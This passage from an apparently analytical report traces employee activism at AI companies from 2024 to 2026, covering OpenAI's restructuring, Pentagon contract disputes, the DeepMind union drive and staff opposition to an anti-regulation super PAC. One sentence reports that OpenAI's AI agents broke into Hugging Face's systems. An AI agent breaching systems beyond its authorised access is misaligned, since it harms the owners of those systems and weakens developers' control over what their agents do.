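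Later that month a second group wrote to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Fortune counted more than 30 signers, nine of them former OpenAI employees. The others included Hinton, Stuart Russell and the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell. The signers urged both officials to intervene, arguing that the plan would remove important safeguards and endanger OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity.

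No current employee was publicly among the twelve or the nine. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff had helped defeat a non-profit board that used its control to dismiss the chief executive, yet seventeen months later former staff were asking public officials to preserve that control.

### Who changed OpenAI's mind

On 5 May 2025, about two weeks after the letter, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI would still remove the limit on investors' returns. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the directors had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

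The attorneys general deserve most of the credit. They oversee charities in their states and can ask a court to stop one from giving away its assets or abandoning its purpose. An objection from either could have delayed the restructuring past the investors' deadline. They had also started well before the former employees spoke up. In December 2024 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told the court in Musk's case that she was reviewing the plan, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked OpenAI for information. Dozens of California charities and community groups had also petitioned Bonta.

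The court had a smaller role. In March 2025 the judge refused Musk's request to halt the restructuring while the case continued, and when OpenAI changed its plan, no court had ordered it to keep non-profit control. The brief may still have worried the company's lawyers, since it showed that a dozen insiders were willing to contradict OpenAI's account of its history.

The former employees' contribution is harder to judge. Their letter came out shortly before the announcement, but a decision of this size had probably been under negotiation for more than two weeks. Taylor did not mention them, though a company has an obvious reason to credit public officials rather than its critics. They most likely strengthened a case that the attorneys general were already building, by supplying evidence about OpenAI's promises and making it embarrassing for either official to approve the plan quietly.

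The final terms, which OpenAI and the attorneys general announced on 28 October 2025, gave the critics part of what they wanted. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, took a stake of about 26% in the new company, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%, and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not the interests of shareholders. A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the company from releasing a model.

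These conditions are stronger than a company policy because OpenAI agreed to them with officials who can take it to court. But investors' returns are no longer capped, so the non-profit gave up its claim to everything above the old cap. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the business is largely run by the same people who are responsible for restraining it.

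### Why a few people can be enough

Employees who appeal to an outside authority avoid the hardest part of collective action inside a company, which is recruiting enough colleagues to make a threatened stoppage costly. They need an official who can already compel the company to act, and useful information that the official lacks. A few credible witnesses may be enough. Twelve former employees from different teams and years are much harder to dismiss as bitter than one is, but a hundred more who remember the same meetings would add little.

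That is also why former employees can lead these appeals. People who have already left a company can't strike, but their testimony remains useful for years. It probably helped that OpenAI released most former staff from their non-disparagement agreements. Saunders used this freedom to sign the court brief and both appeals to Newsom, and to testify to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) draws on his three years at the company.

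The two disputes ended differently largely because the officials had different decisions to make. The attorneys general had a legal duty to protect a charity's assets, and OpenAI's promises to its staff were relevant to whether the plan betrayed the charity's purpose. Newsom had no comparable duty to sign a bill. He was choosing between competing political and economic interests, and employees were one small group among many.

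The defenders of non-profit control also had an easier task than the supporters of SB 1047, because they were trying to stop a change. OpenAI needed the attorneys general not to object, so any doubts those officials had gave them bargaining power with the company. The bill's supporters needed Newsom to approve it, and the companies that opposed it would win if he refused.

Staff who appeal to an official also lose control of what happens next. The attorneys general negotiated the final terms with OpenAI, and the former employees had no vote on them. Bonta also obtained a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California, which mattered to the state's economy but was not one of the safeguards the former employees had asked him to protect.

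## 2024 to 2026: letters and a union vote over military contracts

Google's staff won their dispute over Project Maven in 2018, but by 2024 the company was selling AI to armed forces again. In 2026 the Pentagon told AI companies that it would buy only models it could use for any lawful purpose. Employees of Google, Google DeepMind and OpenAI responded with letters, a court brief and a campaign for union recognition. These efforts did not stop a contract, but OpenAI tightened the wording of its agreement within days, under pressure from staff, customers and a rival. In December 2026 DeepMind's London employees were about to vote on a union.

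### The DeepMind letter of May 2024

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the London lab's leaders obtained a promise that nobody would use its technology for military purposes or surveillance. TIME described how that promise weakened. An independent ethics board meant to govern the technology met only once, and Google's general AI Principles took its place. DeepMind's leaders tried to win more autonomy in 2021 and failed. In 2023, Google merged the lab with its other AI research team, Google Brain. By then, Google's cloud business was selling DeepMind's technology as part of its ordinary services, and its customers included Israel's defence ministry.

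In a letter dated 16 May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees asked their leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, to cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and to set up a body to keep them out in future. The signers said their letter was not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict, but they linked to reports about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. A month earlier, Google had fired employees who had protested against the contract.

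TIME put the signers at about 5% of DeepMind's staff, which implies a workforce of about 4,000. A similar share signed over Maven, but the DeepMind signers all worked in the division whose technology they objected to selling. They would have been about 0.1% of all Alphabet employees.

Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered the letter at a staff meeting in June. She said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's cloud customers were bound by its terms of service. This did not resolve the signers' complaint, which was about what customers did with general-purpose technology that DeepMind had already built. Several Google employees told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company could see little of how governments used its cloud, so it might have been unable to check whether they followed the terms. Google said that Nimbus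 was not directed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence. One signer called the company's statement "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser".

Three months after the letter, Google had met none of the three requests. The signers had not threatened to do anything if it refused, and the public did not know about the letter until TIME reported on it. The signers may also have written to people who lacked the power to help, since a DeepMind employee had told TIME in April that military contracts were no longer really the lab's decision.

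### The Pentagon's demands on Anthropic

Anthropic was already working closely with the armed forces when the dispute of February 2026 began. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that it had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, now wanted its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic agreed but insisted on two exceptions.

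One was mass surveillance of people inside the United States. Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with the technology. Government agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could automatically combine these records into a picture of any person's life, and do so on a huge scale.

The other exception was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Amodei thought they might prove critical to national defence, but objected that AI models were not yet reliable enough to control them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability, but he said the Pentagon had not accepted.

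According to Tom's Hardware, the Pentagon gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to comply or lose a $200 million contract. It also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, and to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". That label is meant to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging military systems, and the government had never applied it to an American company. Amodei pointed out that the two threats were contradictory, because the label implied that Anthropic's model was dangerous while invoking the Act implied that it was essential. The day before the deadline, he announced that Anthropic would not comply.

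The same day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. If so, Anthropic's exceptions would have restricted the department very little. But buying commercial data and analysing it with AI is lawful, so a promise to obey the law does not rule it out. The terms the Pentagon wanted would therefore still have allowed much of what Amodei meant by mass surveillance.

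The administration cancelled Anthropic's contracts and applied the label. Anthropic's staff had no need to protest, since their chief executive had taken the position many of them would presumably have asked for. Instead, employees faced pressure to protest at Google and OpenAI, which were both negotiating with the Pentagon over classified work.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

More than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, asking the company to apply Anthropic's two limits to Gemini, its family of AI models. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* reported, citing the New York Times, that Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. The signers were therefore asking a sympathetic executive to use his influence, as the DeepMind staff had tried in 2024.

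A second letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", was open to staff at both Google and OpenAI. Its signers asked the two companies' leaders to put aside their differences and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* quoted the letter's description of the Pentagon's tactics: "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in." The signers argued that these tactics could work only if employees at each company did not know where those at the other stood. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the letter's stated purpose was to create "shared understanding and solidarity".

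If both companies refuse the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon has to compromise or manage without them. A company that expects its rival to sign has less reason to refuse, because it would lose the contract and the Pentagon would still get a model. A public letter with signers from both companies could make each company more confident that the other would also refuse. This reasoning applies Chwe's argument about common knowledge to two companies instead of a crowd.

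The organisers said they had no connection with any AI company, political party or advocacy group, so no employer could discipline them. They verified that every signer was a current employee but let people withhold their names. The number of signers rose quickly, and about half chose to remain anonymous.

| Date in 2026 | Google signers | OpenAI signers | Total | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
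| 26 February, 5:30 pm Pacific time | more than 160 | more than 40 | more than 200 | Axios |
| 27 February | almost 400 | more than 50 | more than 450 | Engadget |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 | Mr Branding |
| 10 March | not given | not given | nearly 900 | Nolan |

The most precise count is from Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). Mr Branding is a blog that reposts other sites' articles, but its count is consistent with earlier and later figures. TechRadar later put the total at almost 1,000.

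Axios put Alphabet's workforce at nearly 200,000 and estimated OpenAI's at fewer than 10,000. By those figures, about 0.3% of Alphabet's staff and at least 0.9% of OpenAI's had signed by 28 February. OpenAI's share would have been 1.9% if it had 5,000 employees. Both OpenAI figures are far below the 97% of its employees who signed in support of Altman in 2023, when their executives were on their side.

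The letter also had very little time to work. On the Thursday evening, a day before the Pentagon's deadline, it had just over 200 signatures. Engadget reported that xAI had agreed earlier that week to supply the Pentagon, so the common front was already incomplete. Although employees could show one another that they were united, they had no authority to commit their companies.

In a separate letter, worker groups at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft made wider demands, asking executives to reject the Pentagon's advances and to tell staff about contracts with the agencies carrying out President Trump's deportation programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*.

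### OpenAI signs

On Friday 27 February, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed.

The company published part of the contract the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. But the contract let the department use the models for "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had refused. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the department's own policy required human control, so on its face that clause added little to existing rules.

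OpenAI argued that the contract was only one of several safeguards. It would run the models on its own cloud servers and keep control of its safety systems, including classifiers (programs that look for prohibited uses). Engineers and safety researchers with security clearance would be involved in the work. OpenAI also said that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only agreement did not allow. It said the contract referred to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood, so a later change in the law would not loosen the contract's limits.

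On 2 March OpenAI announced additions to the contract. The new text barred anyone from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons, including tracking them with personal data bought from commercial sources. That was the loophole Amodei had described four days earlier. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave some room for argument about incidental surveillance, but the amended contract restricted the Pentagon more than the original had.

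Employees can claim some of the credit for the new wording. Nolan reported that the deal had caused dissent inside OpenAI and customer boycotts of ChatGPT, and that Altman apologised publicly for being "sloppy and opportunistic". Meanwhile, Amodei was calling OpenAI's approach "safety theater". Staff, customers and a competitor all complained in the same few days, so nobody can say how much the 93 or more signatures contributed. Changing the wording was also a much smaller concession than giving up the contract, which may be why OpenAI moved so fast.

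At least one senior employee, Caitlin Kalinowski, left over the agreement. She had run OpenAI's hardware and robotics work for about sixteen months, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Her complaint was partly about haste, and OpenAI had to amend the contract three days after reaching it, which gives the complaint some support.

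### The court brief for Anthropic

On 9 March Anthropic filed two lawsuits against the supply-chain designation. The same day, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Dean, asked to file an amicus brief supporting the company, Nolan reported. They signed in a personal capacity. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Jeff Dean, Google Chief Scientist, and other AI researchers* (2026) reported that the case had gone to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, and that Anthropic wanted her to suspend the government's actions while it continued.

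The signers wrote in the brief that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness. They also told the court that researchers widely shared the concerns behind Anthropic's two limits. According to The Decoder's summary, their reasons were that AI systems make things up, that even the people who build these systems cannot fully explain the systems' decisions, and that nobody can undo a lethal mistake. The signers compared the two uses to riding a child's tricycle on an interstate highway, which is physically possible but too dangerous to allow.

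Like the former OpenAI employees who had written to a court in 2025, these signers offered expertise, so their small number mattered less. Signing the brief was also safer than it may look. OpenAI had already said publicly that the government should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so its employees were agreeing with their employer on the central question. But they implicitly contradicted it by endorsing Anthropic's limits as well founded, which raised the question of why OpenAI had accepted looser terms.

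The litigation was still going on in June, when the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supported Anthropic's request for a ruling without a full trial. Four other organisations joined the brief, including the libertarian Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

### Google's classified contract

In April news leaked that Google was close to a similar agreement. ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reports that more than 560 employees, including over 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter to Pichai. The February letter had asked for two limits, but this one asked Google to refuse all classified work, because on a classified network the models could contribute to autonomous weapons or mass surveillance without employees finding out.

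In late April, Google signed a contract allowing the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The contract says the technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and "should not be used for" them. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording did not oblige the Pentagon to do anything. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that stopped the government from doing something lawful. The published part of OpenAI's contract included no such duty, but OpenAI had published only a small part, so the full contract may include one.

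Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, and called its terms "shameful". Management did not give way, and Google said in a memo to staff that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to.

The number of signers passed 600 around the time of the agreement and later reached about 1,000, according to one DeepMind researcher. That is 0.5% of Alphabet's staff, roughly a tenth of the share that signed over Maven. The researcher attributed the drop to a lack of awareness, saying that Google had never clearly told staff that it was negotiating or had signed, and that some employees did not know there was a letter. The news spread slowly because the company had closed many of its internal mailing lists after Maven. Fewer people may also have objected.

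Google also had more to lose by refusing than it did in 2018, when it could let a small contract lapse and lose only future business. In 2026 it had just seen the government cut off Anthropic and order defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Google could also argue that its terms were ordinary, since OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar ones. The Pentagon had in effect raised the amount of employee pressure needed to win a concession at every company it dealt with, so even a protest as large as the one against Project Maven might have failed.

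### The companies' case for accepting

OpenAI made the fullest public case for these contracts. It wrote that the US military "absolutely needs" strong AI models because potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems. It believed the technology would bring new risks and that the country's defenders should have the best tools to deal with them. It also wanted to calm the conflict between the government and the AI companies, and said it had asked the Pentagon to offer all of them the same terms and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic.

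The argument was also about who should decide. OpenAI held that AI companies should work closely with the democratic process, and Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked whoever was in power. Neither a few hundred engineers nor a chief executive has a mandate from voters to set limits on the armed forces. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but answered that a supplier can still decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe. The objection to Altman's view is that Congress had not yet decided whether to allow AI analysis of purchased data on a national scale, so the practice was lawful by default.

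OpenAI also claimed that a company can protect people better by taking military work than by refusing it. It wrote that other AI companies had loosened their models' safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on written usage policies, while it would keep its safeguards running and its staff involved. This is a serious argument for OpenAI's contract, if the arrangements work as described. It is much weaker for Google's contract, which lets the government ask for changes to the safety filters.

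The immediate danger may also be smaller than some protesters feared. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan conceded that current language models are too slow and too large to run on something like a drone. He worried more that once companies have handed over general-purpose models with few conditions, they will find it hard to impose conditions on more capable ones.

Some DeepMind staff would reject the contracts even with Anthropic's two limits. In Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, one employee said that even purely administrative use of the company's models was still helping Israel to commit what the employee called genocide. Better contract language cannot satisfy staff who want no military use at all, and Google would have to give up far more to meet that demand.

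### The DeepMind union

After two years of letters, some DeepMind employees in London turned to a union, which a company cannot simply ignore. Members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at the lab voted to seek recognition, which would give the union the right to bargain with management for staff. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, citing the Guardian, dated the vote to April, when the Pentagon deal was close. The workers pointed to the Iran war and the treatment of Anthropic as evidence that the Pentagon was not a responsible partner.

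The union reported that 98% had voted in favour. Only CWU members voted, not all of the roughly 1,000 London staff the union hoped to represent (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The union announced the percentage without turnout or membership figures. The 98% would be about a tenth of the office if 100 members voted, and about half if 500 did. The result shows that people who had already joined a union wanted it recognised, as would be expected, but it provides almost no evidence of what their colleagues wanted.

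In early May the CWU and a second union, Unite, wrote to management and gave it ten working days to recognise them or agree to mediated talks. After that they would begin the legal procedure for compelling recognition. The staff behind the bid had four main demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the Israeli and US militaries
- the return of the pledge, dropped in 2025, not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms
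- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for each employee to refuse, on moral grounds, to contribute to a project

The right to refuse work would matter most to an individual engineer. The nine people who refused to build Google's air gap in 2018 had no such right and depended on an executive's goodwill. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff also wanted a say in ethics reviews and deployment decisions, or even a seat on Alphabet's board. The campaigners were also considering "research strikes", in which staff would refuse work likely to improve core products such as Gemini. Such a strike could do damage without interrupting any service, because a frontier company that stops improving its models soon falls behind.

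DeepMind replied on 19 May. It rejected voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through ACAS, the public body that mediates in British labour disputes, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The union welcomed this and expected a formal ballot of staff within months. In Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), a company spokesperson described the rejected request as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", but none of the four demands concerns these subjects.

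In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had taken part in the union campaign, resigned over Google's military contracts and urged colleagues in her resignation letter to "stay human". She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she had stopped work the day after Google announced its Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday for what was in effect a one-person strike.

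Liguori also made public DeepMind's employment contract for researchers, which forbids them for life from expressing negative opinions of the company. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that DeepMind was looking to amend these non-disparagement terms retroactively. OpenAI had backed down over similar terms in 2024, also after one person's refusal and a burst of publicity. Both companies could give way on these terms without losing business, whereas Google had not given way on a contract it wanted, despite hundreds of signatures.

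A change in British law also helped organisers by giving unions a right to enter workplaces. In November, Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Recruiters can now meet staff in person, which partly makes up for the internal forums that Google has closed.

By 1 December the ballot had still not taken place. About 1,200 London employees can vote, and the union will win if more vote yes than no. Organisers hope over half will take part. If just over half do, 301 yes votes, or about 25% of the office, could be enough. The ballot will give the first reliable measure of opinion among DeepMind's London staff, because it is secret and they can vote without worrying that colleagues or managers will see their names.

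Employees told Steinhorn that management had been "timid" in opposing the union since Liguori's disclosures, though these employees support the campaign and may be optimistic. They believe they have unusual leverage because researchers are hard to replace and DeepMind has had no layoffs in years. Management's main argument now is that a recognised union could legally negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts the company accepts. Under British law, a union can compel bargaining only over pay, hours and holiday. To get a right of refusal or an ethics body, staff would have to persuade DeepMind to agree to more than the law requires, and the threat of a research strike may help them more in those talks than recognition would.

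## May to October 2026: OpenAI staff and the company's political influence

In June 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff that he had no plans to give more money to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against strict AI regulation. He and his wife had already given it $25 million, and the fund was expecting another $25 million. A few OpenAI researchers had objected to the connection, without organising a petition or a walkout. Some employees also say they helped change the company's position on state AI laws.

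### The fund and its backers

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a type of US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support AI-friendly politicians in both parties. The super PAC says it favours federal rules and opposes only those that would stifle innovation. In 2025 it and an affiliated group, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign urging Congress to override state AI laws, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

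Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, which sets safety and reporting requirements for the largest AI developers. It spent about $8.2 million against him, and groups that wanted stronger safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting him. He narrowly lost his primary, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026).

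OpenAI did not donate to such groups itself. When Anthropic gave $20 million to a group campaigning for more regulation, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told staff in a memo that OpenAI would not do the same. According to Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, his reason was that the company wanted to keep control of its political spending.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, each gave the fund $12.5 million, making him one of its largest donors. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the fund, estimated that the couple had contributed about a third of everything it had raised. Brockman said he was giving in a personal capacity. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that some employees saw the gift as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation.

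### The May meeting and the June statement

In the spring, employees complained to Lehane's team about the fund and about some of OpenAI's own lobbying. One employee told Transformer that staff pressed Lehane in a tense meeting in May to clarify how the company and the fund were related. Lehane had himself advised on the fund's creation, and people in AI policy circles believed that he had picked one of its two leaders, the Democratic operative Josh Vlasto. Neither OpenAI nor the fund denied this when Transformer asked. OpenAI said that Lehane had been consulted at the start and was no longer involved.

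On 1 June Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff a preview of a blog post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). In it, OpenAI stated that it had never donated to a super PAC, did not direct Leading the Future and could not see into its operations, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It also told groups that lobby on AI to be honest about whom they represent and to avoid astroturfing (passing off a paid campaign as a grassroots one).

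Some of the critics were pleased. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed the statement and said he disliked much of what he had heard about the fund. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, said that "we can now show congressional staff this blogpost".

The post did not mention Lehane's part in setting up the fund. Transformer also found that Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, which is part of the fund's network, had named OpenAI on 3 May as one of four entities funding his project. He later said that the corporate funders "all have a say". OpenAI and the fund both denied that the company had contributed anything. Leamer may have been referring loosely to Brockman's money, but if so, he was ignoring the distinction between Brockman and the company that OpenAI wanted its employees and the public to accept. Days after the post, Build American AI admitted that one of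 its contractors was behind several anonymous fake accounts on X.

Ten days after the post, Brockman sent staff a Slack message about the fund. He wrote that he felt terrible that it kept reflecting on OpenAI and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He said he had been thinking about how to turn it around and had no plans to donate more "at this time".

### Staff donations to a rival fund

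In mid-July, WIRED reported that seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that backs candidates who favour tighter safety rules for frontier AI companies. Most of the money came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who gave $200,000. Wolfe and two other researchers, Gabriel Wu and Julie Steele, gave $5,000 each, and Guardrails said that at least three more employees would appear in later filings.

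Cerón Uribe also gave $200,000 to a super PAC supporting Bores and $28,000 directly to three candidates, including Scott Wiener, who introduced SB 1047 in California. He told WIRED that his four years of safety research could be wasted unless they led to rules that hold private companies accountable.

Brockman and his wife had given more than 100 times as much to Leading the Future as the seven employees gave to Guardrails. By the end of June, Leading the Future had received $75.8 million and Guardrails about $742,000. Mission Local reported that two OpenAI employees had given Guardrails $205,000, which would be more than a quarter of its receipts to that date, and that the fund had spent nearly $300,000 supporting Bores.

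The donations were also a form of visible action, because US campaign filings show a donor's name and employer. A large gift therefore exposes an employee as much as a named signature does, and costs far more. But it requires no coordination. Cerón Uribe's $200,000 was useful whether or not colleagues joined him, whereas the first signature on a letter achieves little unless others follow.

The seven donors made up about 0.1% of OpenAI's staff, assuming the company had 7,000 employees. Reporters paid attention because the donors included AI risk researchers who were openly opposing their company's president. Sneha Revanur, the founder of the AI-policy group Encode, thought the gifts also reflected well on OpenAI because they suggested that its employees felt free to contradict their leaders.

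### Why Brockman stopped giving

The New York Times made Brockman's decision public on 30 September. Two days later, Lovely (2026) drew on internal Slack messages to credit the staff with the decision in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. Guardrails Alliance attributed it to pressure from inside and outside the company.

Brockman's June message supports the staff's claim more directly than anything Google's executives said about Maven in 2018. Diane Greene said the backlash was terrible for the company, but she could have meant backlash from the press, while Brockman wrote about the effect on his colleagues. However, he was writing to those colleagues, so he had good reason to emphasise concern for their feelings over any other motive.

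The dates make it uncertain how much staff pressure affected Brockman's decision. Leading the Future had told the New York Times in February that the second $25 million would arrive by the end of March. It had not arrived when staff confronted Lehane in May, so Brockman was already late, either because he had doubts or for an unrelated reason. In an interview that month he said he did not agree with all of the fund's spending. Staff may have persuaded him to refuse a payment he had only delayed, or they may have been complaining for longer than the published accounts show. The WIRED report on the Guardrails donations cannot have influenced him, because it came out a month after his message.

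*OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) puts more weight on public opinion. Americans had turned sharply against AI and data centres, and the fund's reputation had become a liability to candidates and companies associated with it. Politico reported in July that people in AI politics called the fund "the Death Star". That same month, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. In September, about 100 Democratic campaign workers urged their party's leaders to refuse the fund's money.

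Most of this happened after Brockman wrote to staff in June. It helps explain why he did not resume giving over the summer, but only the hostility that had built up by the spring could have affected his original decision.

Brockman also gave up very little. He kept $25 million of his own money, and the staff were not asking OpenAI to lose a contract or delay a product. The employees had distanced him from the fund but had not done much to stop it. By the end of June it had about a quarter less than it would have had with the second gift, but Andreessen Horowitz, or its founders, had put in $50 million, and the fund could still outspend Guardrails many times over.

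Brockman may have reversed his decision within weeks of the New York Times story. A later Chinese-language report, 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, described a $25 million gift from the Brockmans to Leading the Future and said it raised doubts about OpenAI's safety commitments. However, their original contribution was also $25 million, so the report may be describing that gift rather than a new one.

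### Changes on state bills

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers and other employees say they also helped move the company's lobbying away from resisting regulation and towards working with lawmakers in several states.

Their best example is Illinois, where OpenAI had supported a bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Employees told the company they were disappointed, and within weeks it dropped the bill and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger one that requires transparency from developers. Build American AI also endorsed SB 315 after it had passed, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act despite having spent millions against Bores. Andreessen Horowitz has long opposed state-by-state AI regulation, so Transformer read these endorsements as moves towards OpenAI's position. If OpenAI did have some influence over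 Leading the Future, which both deny, pressure from its staff may have had effects outside the company.

In California OpenAI changed its position much later. On 9 September Lehane (2026) endorsed four bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. SB 813 would create a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. The other two concerned children's use of companion chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a biological weapon. All four had already passed the legislature and needed only the governor's signature, so OpenAI's support came too late to affect any vote.

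It was still a marked change from 2024, when Kwon opposed SB 1047 and argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Lehane continued to prefer federal rules for independent assessments, but he now wanted states to act until Congress did. He hoped states would adopt similar safeguards, which Congress could later turn into national law.

OpenAI does not credit its staff with these changes. A spokesperson told Curi that the company has a lot of internal debate, but that its positions ultimately follow from "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how fast it is advancing. Lehane similarly wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some of the California bills because of a recent jump in capabilities.

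That explanation fits California better than Illinois. By September OpenAI had dealt with the Hugging Face incident and developed Astra, a much more capable model, but it had switched bills in Illinois before either became public. It may have been responding to earlier, unpublished results. The explanation also does not rule out staff influence, because researchers are usually the first to see what a new model can do, and executives depend on them to interpret the results.

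OpenAI also had political reasons to change. People close to the AI companies told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and were trying to shape it instead of only resisting it. In early September, Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported that OpenAI had hired three people to work on state policy as efforts to regulate AI intensified in both parties. A company that expects laws in many states has a commercial interest in making them alike. OpenAI would therefore probably have accepted more regulation in 2026 without any pressure from staff. The employees' complaints more plausibly affected how soon it did so and whether it kept defending the liability shield in Illinois.

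### The leverage of a few researchers

Curi attributes the employees' influence to the shortage of top researchers, which has also driven up their pay. Some also vest their shares on better terms than most startup employees, so they may lose less by leaving. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers.

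Their freedom to post on X adds to this. AI companies let researchers comment publicly on rivals, results and the risks of AI, and some researchers have large audiences. If an executive ignores one of them, the company may lose a scientist it cannot easily replace and then have to answer their criticisms in public. Colleagues can join in without resigning, as several Anthropic employees did when they endorsed criticisms by Jacob Coxon, who had just left the company.

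The most valuable researchers may not have led the campaign over Leading the Future. Several of the employees who objected under their own names work on alignment or on AI's effects on society. Their skills are scarce, but OpenAI could lose them without immediately falling behind in building more powerful models. No published account describes a threat to resign over the fund. Executives had no easy way to check whether the researchers they most needed agreed with the critics, and may have worried that they did.

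The Trump administration also noticed the researchers' influence. A source close to it complained to Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed, calling the company an incredible partner and pointing to a safety accord it had just signed with the president. But officials who negotiate with OpenAI now have to consider whether its scientists will accept the result. This gives the researchers more power and executives a reason to want less public dissent.

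### The October dismissals

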